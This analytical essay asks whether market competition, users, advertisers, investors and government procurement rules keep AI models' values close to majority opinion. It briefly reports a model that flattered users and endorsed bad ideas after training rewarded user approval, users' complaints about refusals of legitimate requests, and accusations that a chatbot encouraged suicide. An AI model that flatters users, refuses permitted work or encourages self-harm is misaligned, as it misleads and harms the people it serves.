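*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single user and several developers, none of whom fully shares the user's goals. In its example, a doctor wants the best treatment for each patient and can consult models from several drug companies. Each company also wants patients to be treated well but would like the doctor to prescribe its own drugs. One company's extra sale is another's loss, so averaging the companies' goals cancels out their commercial interests and leaves the doctor's goal.

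They prove that in this situation, a doctor who tries every model and picks the best will do almost as well as with a model that fully shared the doctor's goals. Suppose the doctor were doing badly. Any company could then win the doctor over by offering the ideal model. If none does so, each company must like the current outcome at least as much as the one the ideal model would bring. But the average of the companies' goals is the doctor's goal, so the doctor must like the current outcome at least as much too, which contradicts the assumption that the doctor was doing badly.

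Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend this to many users with different goals. They compare a market where developers can personalise their models with one where each developer must offer all users the same model. Their analysis uses two conditions.

Weak market alignment requires that each developer's goal split into a separate part for each user, so that what the developer wants from one user does not depend on what another does. It also requires that, for each user, some weighted combination of what the developers want from that user, with no negative weights, come close to what the user wants. Strong market alignment requires each developer's goal to be a weighted combination of the users' goals, again with no negative weights, and every user must have a positive weight in at least one developer's goal. A developer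 that meets the strong condition may care about some users more than others, but it never gains from a user doing badly.

For personalised models, the weak condition is enough. In every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no developer can gain by changing its models alone, user *i*'s expected benefit U_i satisfies

U_i ≥ U_i* − 2ε_U − 2ε_P μ_i

U_i* is what the user would get from a perfectly aligned model that had only the information the developers share. The error ε_U is how far the mix of developers' goals is from the user's goals, and ε_P is how far the developers' goals fail to divide up by user. The factor μ_i is large when the mix relies on developers who care little about that user. If both errors are zero, every user gets at least U_i*. Only some of the developers have to meet the condition. The guarantee holds because a developer can improve its offer to one neglected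 user without changing what anyone else gets.

A common model removes that freedom. Suppose Ann and Ben each want to know which of ten equally likely options is right. Each values the right choice at 0.9, a wrong choice at 0, and making no choice at 0.1. Two developers know the answer. The first gains 0.25 if Ann chooses correctly and 0.75 if Ben makes no choice, and the second has the same interests with the names reversed.

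If both developers' common models withhold the answer, a blind guess is worth 0.09 on average, so Ann and Ben make no choice and get 0.1 each. Each developer gets 0.75. A developer that revealed the answer would inform both users and get only 0.25, so withholding it is an equilibrium, even though this case meets the weak condition exactly. With personalised models, the first developer tells Ann the answer and the second tells Ben. Both users get 0.9, and each developer gets 0.25, less than when both withheld the answer. Collina and colleagues compare this to a classic result about prices, in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete away their profits.

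Under strong market alignment, a common model can serve everyone nearly as well if one way of answering, such as telling users everything the developer knows, is best for all of them at once. But a new user can make existing users worse off. In one of the paper's examples, a user's benefit falls from 1 to two thirds when a second user arrives whom the developer would rather keep uninformed. A developer that takes a common model into a new country could likewise reduce the benefit to its existing users. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantee.

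### The test on survey data

Collina and colleagues tested whether the two conditions are realistic, using the American survey questions and model answers that Santurkar and colleagues published in 2023. They treated groups of Americans as the users and language models as the developers. A weighted mix of models matched each group's opinions better than the best single model did, and the match improved as they added models. The strong condition was harder to meet, with errors 30 to 40 percent larger. Among political groups, very conservative people were consistently the hardest to match.

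This is evidence that the conditions may be achievable, but it does not show the effect of competition, because nobody was competing. The test also measured the average error, while the theorems depend on the worst error over all possible cases, and the models in the data are obsolete. A mix of models can match many different users only if the models differ, and today's models give very similar answers on political questions. If their developers' goals are similar too, a user whose views lie outside that narrow range has less protection than the theorems seem to offer.

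### Can users judge a model?

All of these guarantees require users to recognise the model that serves them best. In the single-user paper, Collina and colleagues call their analysis "highly stylized" and acknowledge that it assumes the user draws correct conclusions from what the models reveal and acts on them optimally. They also prove one result for a user who sometimes picks a worse option by mistake, but that user must still report their beliefs accurately to every model.

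Users can judge some value choices easily. They notice a refusal at once, and surveys suggest that Americans can detect a political slant when researchers show them an answer. Omissions are much harder to notice. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that newspapers slant the news by omitting facts, so only a reader who compares papers with opposite slants can get all the facts. Someone who asks one chatbot a question in private has no second answer to compare, and comparing answers won't help if every model omits the same thing.

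Users may also prefer a model that serves them badly. In the theorems, users want to act correctly on the facts, but the readers Mullainathan and Shleifer describe partly want to hear that they were right. Competition for such users rewards flattery, and personalisation would fit the flattery more closely to each user.

The theorems also leave out revenue. Their developers care about what users end up doing, such as which drug a doctor prescribes, and gain nothing just from having a customer. A developer that also wants revenue would presumably have more reason to please its users, but the theorems don't show how much more.

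### Pleasing each user and following the majority

In the earlier example, 60 percent of customers are at 2, 25 percent at 5 and 15 percent at 8, while the public divides 30, 40 and 30 percent across the same positions. The table shows how far different models would be, on average, from customers and from the public.

| Model | Average distance from customers | Average distance from adults |
|---|---|---|
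| Common model at 2 | 1.65 | 3.0 |
| Common model at 5 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| Model personalised to each user | 0 | 0, if every adult used it |

The model at 5 matches the public's median but serves paying customers worse than the model at 2. The personalised model suits every customer perfectly, but it gives three quarters of them a position that the median adult doesn't hold. Unlike a court, which can't give each person a different position, the personalised model has no single position, so there is no clear answer to whether it is close to majority opinion.

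When a developer gives every customer the same model, theory predicts that competition will pull the model toward the views of customers who are ready to switch, unless developers gain more by making their models different to avoid a price war. The model will end up near majority opinion only if those customers resemble the public. Where developers can personalise, as with tone or answers to contested political questions, the pull toward a common middle should weaken, and each user's own views should matter more.

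Refusals that protect other people do not fit this pattern. A user who wants instructions for building a bomb is better served, in the narrow sense of the theorems, by a model that provides them. The people the bomb might hurt are not part of the transaction, so their wishes do not enter the calculation. If developers keep such refusals close to what most adults want, competition for the users who make these requests is probably not the reason.

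## Do users, advertisers and investors punish developers for unpopular values?

Competition keeps a developer's values near majority opinion only if enough customers would leave over unpopular ones. Most people could change chatbots in a few minutes, but few seem to choose one for its values. Advertisers and investors could add to the pressure, as both have done with technology companies over content that many people found offensive. So far, though, advertising seems to supply only a small part of developers' income, and outside shareholders at most leading developers cannot outvote the people in control.

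### How easily users switch

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025, recruited mainly through technology forums. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which chatbots they used, 82 percent had used at least two in the past six months and 53 percent at least three. About four in five respondents used a chatbot daily or almost daily, which is more often than most people do.

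Ordinary users seem more settled, apparently trying several chatbots and then sticking mostly to one. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* reports that respondents had used 4.2 chatbots on average, but the median respondent used only one of them every day. AIgazine reports that 68 percent of ChatGPT's users visit no rival site, though this figure may be too high if it misses people who use apps.

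Users do move between AI products over time. According to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, ChatGPT's share of global users fell below half for the first time in March 2026 and reached 46.4 percent by the end of May, when Gemini had 27.7 percent and Claude had 10.3 percent. EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* cites a YouGov survey of Americans who had recently used AI, in which the share who preferred ChatGPT fell 5.9 percentage points between February and July, to 33.7 percent.

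It is much less clear that values cause these moves. Awan and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, nine possible reasons for using each chatbot, including its policy on censorship and content. ChatGPT's users gave their highest rating to its interface (4.06), Claude's to how well it suited their work (3.84) and DeepSeek's to word of mouth (4.02). Content policy was the top reason only for Grok (3.69), which only 26 people rated.

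In the same survey, Awan and colleagues asked what frustrated people most. Of 170 answers, 38 concerned invented facts and 26 concerned censorship, mostly refusals of requests that the user thought legitimate. Political slant was not among the ten most common complaints. Of a developer's value choices, refusals therefore seem to annoy customers most, and the customers who complain want fewer of them. Whether most adults want the same is unknown.

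Users sometimes leave a developer on principle. Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* reports that people cited political and ethical concerns when they changed chatbots in early 2026, after the two developers took different positions on military uses. But stated reasons are weak evidence of how many would have moved anyway. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users about a 25 percent price rise, and 20 percent said they would switch to a competitor. Asking a similar question about values, then checking who actually left, would be far more useful than anything now available.

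Even if every user cared about values, users would not be representative of the public. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* reports, with figures from February 2026, that 61 percent of Americans under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 19 percent of those aged 65 and over. A developer that followed its users' views perfectly would give older people much less weight than an election does.

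### A boycott that faded and one that lasted

Research on consumer boycotts better shows what happens when many customers are angry at once. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya Foods, which sells beans, rice and other staples to many Latino households, praised President Trump. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters urged people to buy more. According to an account by researchers who studied the episode, published by Imperial College London, the boycott side produced 75 percent more social media chatter and dominated the news coverage.

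Yet Goya's sales rose, the opposite of what social media suggested. Food Dive puts the net increase at 22 percent over two weeks. In heavily Republican counties it was 56.4 percent, according to Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023), and the effect had disappeared after three weeks. INFORMS's *How Much Impact Do Boycotts and Buycotts Actually Have on Brand Sales?* reports that a modest boycott lasted up to eight weeks in heavily Democratic counties, but Latino customers, the brand's most valuable, did not buy less. Neither the boycott nor the buycott changed sales for long.

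Bud Light fared much worse. In April 2023 the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney promoted the beer in a social media post, and prominent conservatives called for a boycott. Within weeks sales were about a quarter lower than a year earlier. In May Modelo Especial overtook Bud Light, which had been the best-selling beer in American shops for about two decades. The brewer's revenue in the United States fell by 10.5 percent in the second quarter, and distributors were still suffering a year later. In Penn Today's *Bud Light boycott still hammers local distributors one year later*, Maurice Schweitzer of the Wharton School describes the boycott as a break with decades of largely ineffective ones.

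The two cases differ in several ways that matter for AI. Goya's customers were loyal and had trouble finding substitutes, while Bud Light drinkers could easily switch to a very similar beer. According to an analysis cited by Brauwelt, shops then gave Bud Light less space, which cut sales further, and long media coverage prolonged the dispute. Bud Light also had no surge in sympathetic buying. The brewer's US chief executive issued a statement that didn't defend Mulvaney, so her supporters had little reason to reward the company.

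Like beer, chatbots have close substitutes, but they have no shelf space to lose. A phone maker could still drop one as its default assistant. People also mostly use chatbots in private, so friends can't see who is breaking a boycott.

Bud Light's losses don't show that most Americans objected to the promotion, because a brand loses a quarter of its sales when customers who buy a quarter of its beer leave, whatever the others think. Boycotts are a poor way to enforce majority opinion because they work for whichever group is angry, organised and already close to leaving, like the marginal customers theorists describe.

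### GPT-4o in 2025

In 2025, users twice made OpenAI reverse a decision about its GPT-4o model within days. OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT on 25 April, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them absurdly and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The episode is hard to read as a victory for users' values over a developer's, because users' ratings had helped to produce the flattery that users' public complaints later led OpenAI to remove. By OpenAI's account, the company had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which probably weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. A small group of users had liked the new version in trials before the release. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

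The second reversal was in the opposite direction, toward a warmer model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many people protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and some described losing a companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by the company's own figures only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

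Neither protest was about a moral question that divides the public. Most adults would presumably prefer an honest chatbot to a flattering one, so the April complaints probably pushed toward majority opinion. The August complaints came from a devoted minority who wanted a product they liked, partly for the agreeable manner that other people distrusted. Even 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users was several hundred thousand people, enough to complain loudly.

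These reversals are the best evidence that users can tightly constrain a developer. OpenAI gave way in days, and no supreme court has faced pressure that worked so quickly. In both cases users noticed the change at once because it affected almost every conversation, and OpenAI could give in easily. A lean in occasional answers about politics is much harder to notice, and complaints about it come from both sides. Most chatbots have had such a lean for years, and no one has measured an exodus of users. User pressure therefore looks strong on tone, fairly strong on refusals and weak on contested moral and political positions. On all of them, it reflects the views of keen users more than those of adults in general.

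### Advertisers on YouTube, Facebook and X

A large advertiser can quickly withdraw more money than thousands of subscribers can, and advertisers have pulled their spending from social networks several times. They usually object to what appears next to their ads, because they do not want customers to associate them with a beheading video or a racist post.

The British government, AT&T, Johnson & Johnson and many others suspended their advertising on YouTube in 2017, after *The Times* of London reported that well-known brands' ads were running with extremist videos and earning money for the people who made them. YouTube gave advertisers more control over where ads appeared and stopped placing them on very small channels. Most advertisers returned within months, though Procter & Gamble stayed away for about a year. Alphabet, which owns YouTube, still increased its revenue by more than a fifth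 in 2017.

The Facebook boycott of July 2020 was larger but achieved less. Civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for a month to protest its handling of hate speech, and more than 1,000 took part. But Facebook had millions of advertisers, and estimates of the biggest 100's share of revenue ranged from 6 to 16 percent. If all 100 had left for the month, Facebook would have lost at most about 1.3 percent of a year's revenue. Its revenue in the next quarter was 22 percent higher than a year earlier. Facebook made some concessions on labelling and outside audits, and it banned Holocaust denial that October, but it isn't clear how much the boycott contributed to the ban.

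Advertisers punished X, formerly Twitter, most severely. Many left after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and loosened its moderation, and more left in November 2023 after he endorsed an antisemitic post. Twitter earned about $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021, and outside estimates for 2023 were little more than half that. Some well-known advertisers stayed away for at least two years. Musk publicly swore at the advertisers who had left and did not restore the old moderation rules.

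X suffered the heaviest penalty but changed its policy least, because Musk controlled the company and was willing to lose money. YouTube's managers gave in to a much smaller loss, on an issue where they had little reason to resist. So the size of a penalty predicts its effect poorly unless we also know who would bear the loss and how much they care.

Advertisers probably agreed with most adults about extremist videos. On other subjects they wanted caution, whatever the majority thought. YouTube creators who covered war, suicide or gay life complained that the new system took away their ads too, though a majority may think such subjects are worth discussing.

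### How a government can disarm advertisers

Advertisers have the most power when they act together, but doing so exposes them to antitrust law. In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies in a federal court in Texas. It alleged that they had conspired to deprive it of revenue through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which set common standards for what content ads should avoid. Two days later the federation closed the alliance, denying wrongdoing but citing the drain on its limited resources. The lawsuit had ended the advertisers' main means of coordination before any court considered the merits of the claim.

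In June 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission allowed Omnicom, one of the largest advertising groups, to buy its rival Interpublic for about $13.5 billion. As a condition, Omnicom could not join with others, or adopt its own policy, to steer clients' money away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. Clients can still tell Omnicom where they do not want their ads to appear.

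An advertiser that dislikes a platform's politics can therefore still leave on its own, but an agency can't organise a joint exit by its clients. It is unclear whether the condition would cover a chatbot, since the commission was thinking of news publishers and social networks. Still, the condition shows that a governing coalition can weaken private pressure it dislikes. Its defenders would say that a few agencies should not decide which political views can attract advertising money. That is a reasonable worry about anyone who claims to apply pressure on the majority's behalf without asking what the majority wants.

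### Advertising in AI assistants

ChatGPT is the most important test of whether this pressure reaches AI developers. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ChatGPT's ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026, less than 200 days after they launched. Tens of thousands of advertisers were using them, in more than 40 countries.

Microsoft has placed ads in Copilot since 2023, and Google shows them with the AI answers in its search engine. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its assistant to choose ads for its social networks. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising, so advertisers cannot punish Anthropic by withdrawing ads from Claude.

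Ads are a small part of OpenAI's income. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts the company's revenue at $20 billion before ads contributed meaningfully, which suggests that ads now bring in 5 percent or less. OpenAI would probably lose no more than that share of its revenue if every advertiser left over the model's values.

Advertisers don't seem to be asking for anything to do with values either. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that agencies were complaining publicly about poor results days before OpenAI announced the milestone. Advertisers also worry about where their ads appear. When OpenAI began testing ads, it barred them near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics, though The Digital Voice's *Ads are coming to ChatGPT. Do brands want in?* questions whether it can guarantee this. When The Media Leader raised bereaved families' accusations that ChatGPT had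 encouraged their relatives to kill themselves, an OpenAI advertising executive replied that the company worried about ads near such subjects even more than advertisers did.

If the bar on ads beside political conversations works, an advertiser has little reason to care what ChatGPT says about abortion or immigration, because its ad won't appear beside the answer. Other people won't see the conversation either, unless the user posts a screenshot. By promising users that advertising does not influence the answers, OpenAI also tells advertisers that buying ads gives them no say in what ChatGPT says.

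Pressure from advertisers is currently the weakest commercial pressure on developers and the least related to majority opinion, but that could change if advertising revenue grows as some people expect. Digiday reports forecasts that OpenAI's advertising revenue will reach $53 billion in 2029 and $102 billion in 2030. Advertisers would then matter a great deal, and the history of YouTube suggests that they would push for a bland model that avoids upsetting anyone. But small and medium-sized businesses already supply a material share of ChatGPT's advertising revenue. If that continues, OpenAI will be closer to where Facebook was in 2020, when no group of advertisers was large enough to hurt the company much.

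### Alphabet's shares and the Gemini images

Investors' best-known reaction to a model's values came in February 2024. When users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, it sometimes drew black and Asian people in uniform. It also drew America's founders as people of several races. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. On Thursday 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The following Monday, Alphabet's shares fell by about 4.4 percent, which took roughly $90 billion off the company's value.

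The timing of the $90 billion fall doesn't fit well with the common view that the controversy caused it. The images had been notorious since the middle of the previous week, yet the shares rose by about 1 percent on the day Google paused the feature and hardly moved on the Friday. If investors had simply been reacting to the offence, most of the fall should have come then. A broad market decline doesn't explain the fall either, since American shares as a whole lost less than half a percent on the Monday.

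Generating pictures of people earned Google almost nothing, so a $90 billion fall in its market value makes sense only if investors drew a wider conclusion, such as that Google was managing AI badly and might lose its lead in search. Analysts were voicing that fear at the time. By 18 March the shares were above their level before the fall, helped by a report that Apple might put Gemini on iPhones. The controversy probably contributed to the drop, but more because investors doubted Google's competence than because they objected to its values.

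Google paused the feature because users and the press ridiculed it. Investors reacted only after the pause, when the shares fell.

Most shareholders want profit, and they see a company's revenue every quarter but have no regular measure of how its model answers moral questions. They are therefore likely to punish an unpopular value when they expect it to drive away customers or anger a government. Anthropic warned investors about some of these dangers in its offering documents. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon and the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the stated risks. Investors mostly pass on pressure from customers and governments, and they can increase it if a small loss of customers leads to a large fall in the share price.

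### Who can outvote whom

A falling share price matters most when shareholders can replace the people in charge. At the main American developers they generally can't.

| Developer | Who holds control |
|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes |
| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of the votes between them |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes |
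| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that appoints and removes every director |
| Anthropic | A trust that elects four of seven directors, and the founders, who control the vote for the other three |

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* gives the figure for Zuckerberg's voting power and describes supervoting arrangements as protection against short-term pressure from shareholders. They protect founders whether their views are popular or unusual. Zuckerberg could move Meta's models toward the average American's views or away from them, and the other shareholders could only object or sell.

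OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which means their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. This duty gives the public no vote. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to strike this balance, so a citizen without one who thinks a model's values harm society has no claim under this rule. Courts also give directors wide discretion in how they strike the balance.

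The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the business, but its power comes from choosing the company's directors. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. But the foundation and the company share many directors. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." If Aprill is right, investors' wishes can influence the foundation without investors voting.

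### What Anthropic's shareholders can change

The law required Anthropic to explain its structure to buyers when it offered shares in November 2026, so the available details are unusually exact. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five kinds of share, which separate claims on profits from voting power. The public bought Class A shares, with one vote each. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but almost no votes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent.

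The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. If every Class A shareholder voted for a new director because Claude's answers had offended the public, they would have 49.9 percent of the vote and lose, however many shares the company had sold. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that these shareholders usually cannot change the result of a vote or a board election, "regardless of how they vote".

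Lichtenberg describes two exceptions. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, it follows the Class A holders' vote. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Public shareholders could therefore decide a vote when the founders are split or after most of them have left.

The general shareholder vote fills only three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Its members in October 2026 were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Existing trustees choose new ones and can renew one another's one-year terms without limit. No politician appoints them, so the Trust lacks even the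 slow link to elections that a supreme court has.

The Trust also has only indirect influence over the choices at issue. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors, the directors supervise executives, and the executives and their staff decide what Claude refuses.

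People outside the Trust have had some way of overriding it from the start, but who can do so has changed. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), its designers explain that a large majority of shareholders could override it, and that the required majority would rise over time. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end the Trust. By October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, had found no such power in the company's charter and assumed that it was in the Trust's own agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that since the offering the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which would mean that this power has moved to them from the investors.

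### What investors and staff can still do

Shareholders who cannot vote can sell their shares, but this does the company limited harm. As Zinner notes, trading after the offering moves money between investors and doesn't change how much Anthropic raised. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, a much more reliable reserve than any public goodwill a court can build up.

Investors may still have power over Anthropic because of its large financial commitments. Zinner counts roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The money from the offering easily covers the first year but only 13 percent of the total. Revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, by Mowshowitz's account, and would have to grow a great deal to pay for the rest. Anthropic may therefore need to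 raise money again, and if it expects to, it has reason to avoid alarming investors and lenders.

Some suppliers have more direct leverage over Anthropic because their contracts govern when it can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay. Zinner cautions that the fact that these rights exist does not show that anyone has used them to apply pressure. A supplier would presumably use them to protect its payments, and it is hard to see why it would risk losing a huge customer over how Claude discusses abortion.

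People a company depends on can also overrule those who formally control it. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, which it had the authority to do. Investors pressed for his return, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within days, far sooner than shareholders could have called a meeting, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

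The episode is a poor guide to disputes about values. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a disagreement over safety, led to the dismissal. Employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a high valuation. Staff and investors wanted the same thing that week, but they may well disagree about what a model should refuse or how it should treat a political question, and neither group has a particular reason to side with the majority of adults.

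## How do governments press developers over values, and whose opinion do they carry?

Government pressure on developers tends to carry the views of whoever holds office. In the United States that can mean the president alone, who can set the terms on which agencies buy AI without a vote in Congress. In principle, government pressure could carry majority opinion better than market pressure does, because voters can replace an elected government but not a developer's shareholders or its keenest users.

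### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that developers built according to two principles.

- Truth-seeking: the model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
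- Ideological neutrality: the model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

The last exception is broad because the order lets a vendor meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its model's ideological judgments, for instance by publishing the system prompt. A model with a disclosed slant could therefore qualify.

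The order takes its idea of bias from one side of politics and doesn't name any conservative dogma. Its definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which few people would defend, but also using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many Americans accept and many reject.

The two principles can also conflict. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) cites studies in which factually accurate models look biased because the facts on a contested issue favour one side. An official who judged neutrality by whether both parties liked an answer would sometimes penalise a model for being accurate.

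### What vendors must disclose

The order gave the White House budget office 120 days to explain how agencies should apply the principles. The office's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance after 141 days as memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

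Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They can also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of political bias tests, and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

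New contracts had to include the principles immediately, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that vendors may also face liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies for deceiving the government to get paid.

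These penalties are severe, but vendors can easily meet most of the requirements. As Crowell & Moring note, the memo does not ban any particular model, and many developers already publish some of what it requires. The memo exempts national security systems and free open-source models, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### How the contracts changed

Some agencies applied Vought's memo strictly. In a letter, the Department of Energy (2026) made compliance with the principles a condition of eligibility and payment, and required contractors to pass the principles on to subcontractors at every level.

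The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, changed its position twice. The law firms Fox Rothschild (2026), Jenner & Block and Venable (2026) tracked its drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final text.

| Version | What the contractor must do | Treatment of ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the principles | Names DEI as a dogma that models may not favour |
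| June 2026 draft | Ensure that the model follows them, with no qualifier | Drops DEI, but bans embedding partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts |
| October 2026 final | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | Drops the ban, but lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

Contractors had objected strongly to the June draft. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a contractors' coalition as saying its members generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality", since many resell or operate other companies' models. The software company Palantir asked the GSA to withdraw the rule. The final version also caps what a contractor must pay for removing a model at 25 percent of the affected order's value.

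In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, welcomes the retreat as a sign of "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, remains uneasy, saying that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". The government can also suspend a model at any time, so an official could still use that power to press a developer over its politics.

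The GSA's clause took effect on 19 October. The next day, the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language that still enforces both principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A developer that sells to both agencies will therefore find the same order applied in two ways.

### Did the models change?

OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests for political bias within four months of the order, and Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign. Neither company mentioned the order. The dates suggest that the order did not start this work, though it may have encouraged the companies to publicise it. Anthropic had been training Claude on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024 and reporting on the political bias of each new model since February 2025.

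The chatbots' answers had not moved much a year later either. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes tests that the *Washington Post* ran on leading models in June 2026. According to The Decoder, most of the models still leaned left. GPT-5.5 was the most slanted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time. In March, *PoliticsBench* had placed seven of eight models left of centre. Grok was slightly right of centre on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

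These tests used publicly available models, but the order covers only what agencies buy. A developer could satisfy the order by giving the government's copy its own system prompt, which would not affect the answers most people see.

### What polls show about the principles

Pollsters have asked more about related matters than about the principles themselves. In Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* (2025), a poll from just before the order, 39 percent said generative AI is not a neutral tool, 35 percent said it is, and 26 percent were unsure. Early in 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But people who want more regulation do not necessarily want officials to judge a model's politics.

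The best evidence for the neutrality principle comes from Andrew Hall's study, in which more users trusted the more neutral answers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Most people would presumably also say they want truthful answers. Support for the order's main example is much weaker. In an NBC News poll in March 2025, registered voters split almost evenly over whether to keep or end DEI programmes.

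The order's general wording is probably popular, but its application depends on who decides what counts as a dogma. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that because "political bias" and "truthfulness" are so contestable, the order makes federal contracting a way to discipline developers whose models serve progressive goals. A Democratic president could use the same wording against different developers. The standard would therefore follow the presidency, which is a narrower benchmark than Dahl's lawmaking majority because Congress never voted on the order.

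### What American governments cannot order

An ordinary law that required chatbots to be politically balanced would probably conflict with the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social networks could moderate posts. It returned both cases to lower courts without finally deciding whether the laws were valid. But the majority reasoned that selecting and arranging posts is protected expression, and that a state may not interfere with it to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

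Courts haven't settled how far this protects AI models. Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether a company that leaves moderation to an AI tool has made an expressive choice. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A developer that has written down at length how its model should discuss politics would seem to have a stronger claim than one whose model only learned its behavior from the web.

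Officials cannot avoid these limits by threatening a company in private. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused a New York financial regulator of offering insurers leniency on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA. All nine justices agreed that this would violate the First Amendment if true, because officials may criticise and persuade but not coerce. An appeals court later held that the regulator could not be made to pay damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

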